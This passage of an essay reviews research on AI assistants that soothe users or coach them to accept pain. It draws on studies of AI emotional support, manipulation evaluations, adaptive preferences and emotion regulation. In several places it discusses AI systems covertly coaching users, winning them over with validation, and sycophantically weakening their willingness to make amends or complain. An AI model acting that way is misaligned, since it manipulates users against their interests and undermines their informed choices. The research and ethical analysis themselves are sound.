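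People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Satisfaction was a partial exception, since people who wanted a human but got the AI were still more satisfied than people who talked to a human. Another language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen the AI, so similar replies seem to have worked better for people who wanted them. If this is also true of acceptance coaching, an assistant has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to ask before offering it.

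Talking to the AI made people more likely to want an AI next time. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The difference also held among people who had originally wanted a human.

Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a longer study, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they asked people whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Neither share changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics. The study enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only those who kept up with the conversations and surveys,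 who may have liked talking to ChatGPT more than most.

None of this has to be manipulation. After five minutes with the AI, people thought much better of its ability to support them (d = 0.91), and someone who finds a service better than expected has a good reason to use it again. But in the longer study, people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. The validation may have helped them, or it may have won them over whether or not it helped, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

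A new preference for talking to an AI is not the same as a new attitude toward one's own pain. A man might decide to tell a chatbot about his backache every night and still mind the backache just as much. The preferences were also based only on what people said they would do.

However, the results complicate the self-determination view. Suppose the woman asks her assistant for help with a letter to her insurer, gets unrequested sympathy about her back, and a month later asks it to coach her in acceptance. Her request is real, but the assistant's earlier behaviour made it more likely. It would be better evidence of what she wants if the assistant had also encouraged her to talk to a friend or a therapist.

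### Looking for manipulated values in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The severe form of each appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 5 per cent of conversations about health and wellness had at least a moderate potential for one of the three.

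They also looked for signs that the harm had really happened. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted out of line with their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no cases for value judgments.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, as Sharma and colleagues explain. Their method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Many people who regret something never go back to tell the chatbot, and others realise only years later, or never, that their values have shifted. The method would therefore miss a user who had been successfully manipulated into not minding something. The category also covered mainly moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive, so it might not have included someone's attitude to back pain even if she had complained.

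User ratings would not have revealed the problem, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Asking people about their beliefs before and after a conversation is better than waiting for them to object. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures belief change on a scale from 0 to 100. Beliefs "flip" if they cross the midpoint toward the position the model was promoting, and "strengthen" if they move further in a direction the person already favoured. The evaluation also measures what people do. It counts the model's manipulative behaviour separately from its effect on people, which is important because honest arguments change minds too.

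Researchers could adapt this design to pain. They could measure how much patients mind their pain before and after open coaching, hidden coaching or an unrelated conversation, and then tell everyone what the system had been doing. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". If patients felt that way and went back to minding their pain, it would suggest that the change had depended on their not knowing about the coaching. If they still minded their pain less, the result would be less conclusive, because the hidden coaching might also have made them more forgiving of being coached in secret.

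### Company rules and the law

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that followed these rules could offer the woman acceptance coaching but could not slip it into her conversations. The disclosure check would help less against open nagging, which conceals nothing.

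Anthropic also asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being and not to encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This standard works well when the reflection is independent of the system, but less well when months of the system's coaching have shaped it. And a document that a company uses in training describes how the company wants its models to behave, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

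The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by law, but it sets a high threshold. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
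- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

If hidden coaching led the woman to give up her place on a surgery waiting list and her back got worse, the ban might well apply. If the coaching only made her mind the pain less and didn't change any of her decisions, the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though the coaching was hidden. The case is harder if she stops asking for referrals and her back hurts as much as it would have anyway, but she no longer minds. A court would then have to decide how bad pain is for someone who has stopped minding it in order to say whether she has suffered significant harm. The Act's preamble says that the ban should not affect lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment given with explicit consent, so it is unlikely to affect ordinary ACT.

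California took a narrower approach in Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, which requires safeguards for companion chatbots. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that such laws should clearly cover general-purpose assistants too, because people often start with a practical task and drift into emotional support. They also want laws to address effects that build up over months and to require assistants to notify users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. A similar notice would suit the woman with back pain. When her assistant moves from helping her treat the pain to helping her live with it, it could tell her and ask whether she wants that.

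## When does acceptance become acquiescence?

Suppose the woman with back pain says yes to coaching, and it works. Six months later she minds the pain much less. She has also stopped asking for referrals, and when a letter comes about a new spinal clinic, she puts it in a drawer.

Acceptance, as therapists intend it, lowers how much people mind an experience and leaves them as willing as before to change its cause. Acquiescence lowers both. This gives four possibilities:

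| | Still acts on the cause | Has stopped acting on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Minds it a lot | Struggle | Despair |
| Minds it little | Acceptance | Acquiescence |

In this sense, people can acquiesce only to something that can be changed. The widower who comes to terms with his wife's death is not acquiescing, however calm he becomes. Some people in despair may need to calm down before they can act. If the woman had been too miserable to open her post, coaching might have helped her read the letter.

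She may also have good reasons to stop. Perhaps she has learned that the clinic's operation makes some patients worse and decided against it. She would then look again if the clinic offered something safer. The drawer is more worrying if no offer, however good, would interest her.

Philosophers and economists have argued about similar cases for decades under the name "adaptive preferences", meaning preferences that have shrunk to fit what a person can get.

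### Sour grapes and character planning

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge how well off people are by whether they get what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing, because he no longer wants the grapes.

Elster objects to how the fox's preference formed. The frustration of wanting something out of reach changes the fox's tastes without his noticing. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their own desires, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. A man who misses a promotion might, like the fox, come to feel that the top job was never worth having, or he might set out to enjoy the free time his present job allows. Elster observes that sour grapes usually make people think less of what they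 can't have, while character planners tend to find more to like in what they can have.

If the woman asked for coaching and understood it, she is a character planner. If the assistant coached her secretly, her attitude changed without her knowledge, as the fox's did, though with outside help. Elster's observation also suggests that it is a good sign if she says how glad she is to be gardening again, and a worse one if she says that specialists are all useless anyway.

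But people plan very few of their preferences. Someone who grows fond of the only town he can afford to live in has not made a mistake, even if he never decided to like it.

### Contentment in deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with what people lack. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be more deprived. An assistant that relied on these answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

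Sen concluded that we should judge how people are doing partly by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum turned this idea into a list of capabilities that every government should secure, such as bodily health, use of the senses and freedom of movement. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was just how things were.

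This approach handles the cheerful man in the hostel well, because it counts him as badly off whether he minds or not. It also explains why developers can't rely on complaints to find the people who most need help. But someone other than the person concerned has to decide what belongs on the list.

### Disabled people who rate their lives highly

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). About 54 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Many non-disabled people find such answers hard to believe, and some explain them as sour grapes.

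The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that this explanation assumes what it is supposed to prove. We call a preference adaptive only if we already think the person is missing something important. If we then discount whatever disabled people say in favour of their lives, nothing they could say would change our minds.

There is also evidence that people don't get used to everything. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas published an analysis of long-running German and British surveys that followed people before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction with life fell, and on average it recovered little. This makes the high ratings more credible, because disabled people evidently do report it when their lives get worse. It also means an assistant shouldn't promise a newly disabled person that she will adjust.

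Each criterion for adaptive preferences should therefore distinguish them from real adjustment. A man who loses the use of his legs at twenty might gradually stop caring about playing football. He didn't plan this, so by Elster's criterion he resembles the fox. Nussbaum's list works better for him if freedom of movement means getting around, which he can do with a wheelchair and ramps. It works less well for a blind woman who is happy as she is, because it includes the use of the senses.

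Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that a preference people would endorse on reflection gives them reasons to act, even if it arose by adaptation. The former footballer passes this test easily. The trouble is that the man in the hostel might pass too, and so might the woman with back pain if the coaching had taught her to approve of being coached.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) examines preferences that people form in bad conditions, that conflict with their basic flourishing, and that they would probably give up if their conditions improved and they could think the matter over. Khader warns outsiders not to assume that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. Many are knowingly choosing the best of their bad options.

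Khader's criterion can separate two attitudes in one person. A wheelchair user may be content with her body and with staying at home. If the local buses got ramps, she would probably start going out, but she might still have no interest in treatment for her legs. In that case, only her contentment with staying at home was a response to the inaccessible buses, and nobody has grounds to treat her contentment with her body as false.

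The same reasoning helps with the letter in the drawer:

- If the woman follows up a good offer of treatment, she has accepted her pain without acquiescing.
- If she ignores the offer but would be very glad of the treatment once she had experienced life with less pain, she has probably acquiesced.
- If she ignores it and wouldn't much value the improvement even then, her contentment is probably genuine.

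An assistant can check the first by making sure she hears about new treatments. It can only guess at the other two, although people who have had the treatment could help.

### Do calmer people take less action?

Whether coaching leads to acquiescence depends partly on whether people need their distress in order to act. Psychologists have studied this mostly in politics. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg et al., 2018) reports six studies of 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters. The studies examined reappraisal, or thinking about a situation differently so that it is less upsetting.

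In all six studies, people who reappraised more, or did so more successfully, reported or planned less political action, such as protesting, donating or volunteering. The average standardised coefficient was −0.21, so differences in reappraisal accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in action. When the researchers asked one group two months later what people had actually done, the link was weaker (−0.09) and no longer significant in the main analysis.

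These are correlations, and people who care less about politics may find it easier to stay calm. The last two studies therefore included experiments, with 305 and 295 people. Everyone watched a two-minute film about Donald Trump's first 100 days as president. The researchers had asked some of them to reappraise it, for example by telling themselves that in 20 years it would look like "a blip".

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
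|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion, reappraisal group (1–7) | 3.71 | 3.93 |
| Negative emotion, control group (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.43 |
| Planned political action, reappraisal group (0–88) | 16.54 | 16.93 |
| Planned political action, control group (0–88) | 14.94 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal made people feel better by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It didn't reduce how much action they planned. The reappraisal groups planned slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant.

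Ford and colleagues still think that reappraisal discourages action, because people who felt less upset planned to do less. They estimate that the calming effect lowered planned action by 0.09 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second. If so, something else about the instructions must have raised planned action by slightly more. They suggest that some people resented being told to calm down and became more determined.

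That is possible, but the researchers assigned people to reappraise, not to feel a certain level of anger, so the people who stayed angry may have been the keenest activists to begin with. The simpler interpretation is that a few minutes of calming down didn't change people's plans. But if Ford and colleagues are right about resentment, their experiments would be a poor guide to the effects of an assistant that soothed people without their noticing, because those people would have nothing to resent.

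Some of the other research they cite fits their theory better. In one experiment, people received take-it-or-leave-it offers of a share of some money, and those who reappraised accepted more of the unfair offers. In another study, successful reappraisal was associated with worse psychological health among people whose stress was more controllable. One would expect this if reappraisal sometimes replaces fixing the problem.

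More recently, *Political Is Personal* (Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar, 2026) followed 1,188 people through the 2024 US election. Those who regulated their emotions successfully felt better and planned less political action. The earlier correlation therefore appeared again in a different election, but the study can't show what caused it.

### Accepting a feeling and talking oneself out of it

Someone who reappraises a situation tries to see it as less bad, while someone who accepts a feeling lets it be and need not change her view of the situation. A woman who tells herself that her bad back isn't so terrible has less reason to see a surgeon, but she would have as much reason as before if she let herself be upset about it instead.

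Feinberg and Ford (2020) looked for this difference in daily life in *The Political Is Personal*. In the larger of their two diary studies, 811 Americans answered questions every evening for three weeks about a political event, how they had handled their feelings about it, and how motivated they were to act. Successful reappraisal, distraction and acceptance were all associated with greater well-being, but only reappraisal and distraction were also associated with less motivation to act.

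The supplement to *The Political is Personal* is encouraging for therapists. People who accepted their feelings more successfully reported greater well-being but no less negative emotion, so they apparently felt as bad about politics and coped better with it. But the differences in motivation between the strategies are tiny. When a person succeeded at distraction by one point more than usual, their motivation that day was 0.02 points lower, with the other strategies held constant. For reappraisal, it was 0.01 points lower. For acceptance, it was 0.01 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. Acceptance may be safer than the alternatives, but these differences are too small to suggest that the alternatives are very dangerous.

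Ford's team also ran an experiment in which 1,277 people practised reappraisal, distraction, acceptance or nothing in particular before watching part of a political talk show. They report that their experiments supported the main findings of the diaries. The journal later reported an error in the paper, in *Correction to Ford et al. (2023)*.

### Mindfulness, guilt and making amends

Guilt is a harder case for acceptance, because it often benefits someone other than the person who feels it. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2021) describes eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. In the first, participants wrote about either their previous day or something they felt guilty about. They then listened to a recording that told them either to focus on their breathing or to let their minds wander. Those who had focused on their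 breathing felt less guilty.

Experiments have tested whether people who meditate do less to put things right after wronging someone. In one, described in the Foster School of Business' *Got Guilt?*, participants wrote about a time they had wronged someone. Some then meditated, and everyone divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday present for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. The meditators put 17 per cent less towards the present than the others did, and their lower guilt statistically accounted for the difference.

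Brady and Corns disagree about whether remorse has to bother people to make them apologise, or whether the unpleasant feeling is enough. These experiments can't settle this, because meditation reduced the guilt itself. To test Brady's view, researchers would need people who felt as guilty as before but minded it less.

The effect may also be less reliable than eight experiments suggest. Simon Schindler, Stefan Pfattheicher and Marc-André Reinhard tested a similar idea in five studies using a short breathing exercise. In one, people who had done the exercise were less inclined to make amends after imagining they had harmed a friend. In another, they were less inclined to give up eating habits that cause harm. The other three studies didn't support the hypothesis, but the effect was significant when the researchers pooled all five. According to PsyPost's *Study indicates a brief mindfulness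 meditation exercise results in blunted moral reactions* (2019), the researchers expect the moral effects of mindfulness to depend on context, since calming someone who wants revenge could prevent harm.

Meditation does not make people more selfish in general. *Mindfulness Meditation Activates Altruism* reports that, among 326 people, those randomly assigned to an online meditation session donated part of their payment to charity at 2.61 times the rate of the control group. Hafenbrack and other colleagues also found in 2020 that mindfulness made people more helpful. These results are compatible with the ones about guilt. People give to charity for many reasons, but they often make amends because they feel guilty, so reducing their guilt weakens that motive.

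The type of meditation matters too. In the last of the eight experiments, people practised either focused breathing or loving-kindness meditation, which involves wishing others well. The loving-kindness group was more willing to contact the person they had wronged and apologise. So an assistant could help ease a user's guilt while keeping the wronged person's interests in view, and it could ask whether the user has apologised yet.

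### The therapists' reply

ACT therapists can object that they don't teach acceptance by itself. *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* counts both acceptance and committed action, which means acting on one's values, as parts of psychological flexibility. A patient who accepts her pain and then does nothing has learned only part of what her therapist was teaching.

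This is a fair description of the therapy, and a brief breathing exercise is a poor substitute for it. But the review found far more evidence that training increases acceptance than that it increases committed action.

Even good evidence about committed action wouldn't fully resolve the worry, because people can act on their values without acting on the cause of their pain. If the woman values her garden and her grandchildren, she might spend every day with them, score very well on committed action, and never open the letter from the clinic. To rule out acquiescence, a trial would have to count things like referrals and second opinions.

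The Barcelona trial contains a hint of this, since more ACT patients than comparison patients never had their planned operation. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a patient who finds she can live well without back surgery may be right to skip it. But researchers who test acceptance training on people waiting for treatment should report how many leave the list, and why.

### Two hundred sore wrists

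The choices discussed so far mostly affect the person who makes them. But many problems get fixed only when enough people object to them. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could interfere with this. They worry that developers train AI systems on users' immediate reactions and miss effects that build up over years. Comfort shows up easily in such training because people feel it at once and give the conversation a good rating.

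Denton and colleagues say that in the past, people who suffered the same hardship often grieved or got angry together. If each person now takes their distress to a personal AI, the feeling stays private, which risks "weakening the shared emotional pressure" that leads to public recognition and action. This claim is based on a review of other people's research, and Denton and colleagues don't measure the effect.

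An invented example shows how acceptance could become acquiescence. A company has 200 workers with sore wrists from badly designed workstations, and 20 complaints would force it to replace them. Normally 15 per cent of the workers, or 30 people, would complain, which is enough. Now suppose every worker has an assistant that soothes them about their wrists, and this halves the rate of complaint. Only 15 people complain, so the company does nothing, and each worker feels better but still has sore wrists.

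To compare the outcomes, suppose also that a sore wrist costs a worker 4 points of suffering a week, that soothing lowers this to 3, and that new workstations would arrive after ten weeks and end the problem. Over 50 weeks:

| Who uses the assistant | Expected complaints | New workstations | Suffering per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | After ten weeks | 40 |
| 20 workers | 28.5 | After ten weeks | 30 for those 20, 40 for the rest |
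| Everyone | 15 | Never | 150 |

Soothing everyone leads to more suffering, so it is as wrong on the attitude view as on the experience view. Asking workers' permission doesn't solve the problem. Any one worker gains 10 points by using the assistant while the others don't, and a single complaint will rarely decide whether they get new workstations. All 200 workers could therefore ask to be soothed, fully understanding what it would do to them, and together miss out on the new workstations.

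An ordinary trial would also miss the harm. If researchers gave the assistant to 20 workers and compared them with the other 180, the 20 would do better, because enough workers would still complain for everyone to get new workstations. Up to about two thirds of the workers could use the assistant before complaints fell below 20. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare workplaces where everyone has the assistant with workplaces where no one does.

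The result of the example depends on the numbers chosen. If 100 people would normally complain, halving the rate would do no harm. Research on emotion and political action also does not suggest that soothing would halve the rate of complaint, and Ford and colleagues' experiments found no overall drop in planned action. Soothing might even lead some workers to speak up, if anxiety had kept them silent.

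An assistant can also avoid the problem with fairly little effort. Before it coaches a worker to accept wrist pain, it can ask about the workstation, explain how to report the pain and offer to draft the complaint. If this raised the complaint rate from 15 to 20 per cent, there would be 40 complaints, and the workers could still have help with the pain while they waited. The assistant should mention any risk of annoying the employer and let the worker decide. It shouldn't keep workers upset so that they will complain, because that would be manipulation too. Denton and colleagues are equally worried about systems that stir up strong emotions to keep people engaged.

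None of the research described here directly measures AI-induced acquiescence. Denton and colleagues cite the closest result, from a 2026 paper in Science. In it, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI, which agrees with users too readily, can make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair it. This resembles the finding about meditation and guilt, but the AI flattered people rather than teaching them acceptance.

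A direct test would compare whole workplaces or clinics, some with an assistant that coaches acceptance and some without. Researchers would record how much people mind their pain, which existing trials roughly measure, and how many people report a hazard, ask for a referral or stay on a waiting list. A few months later, they could send everyone a real offer of better treatment and see who replies.
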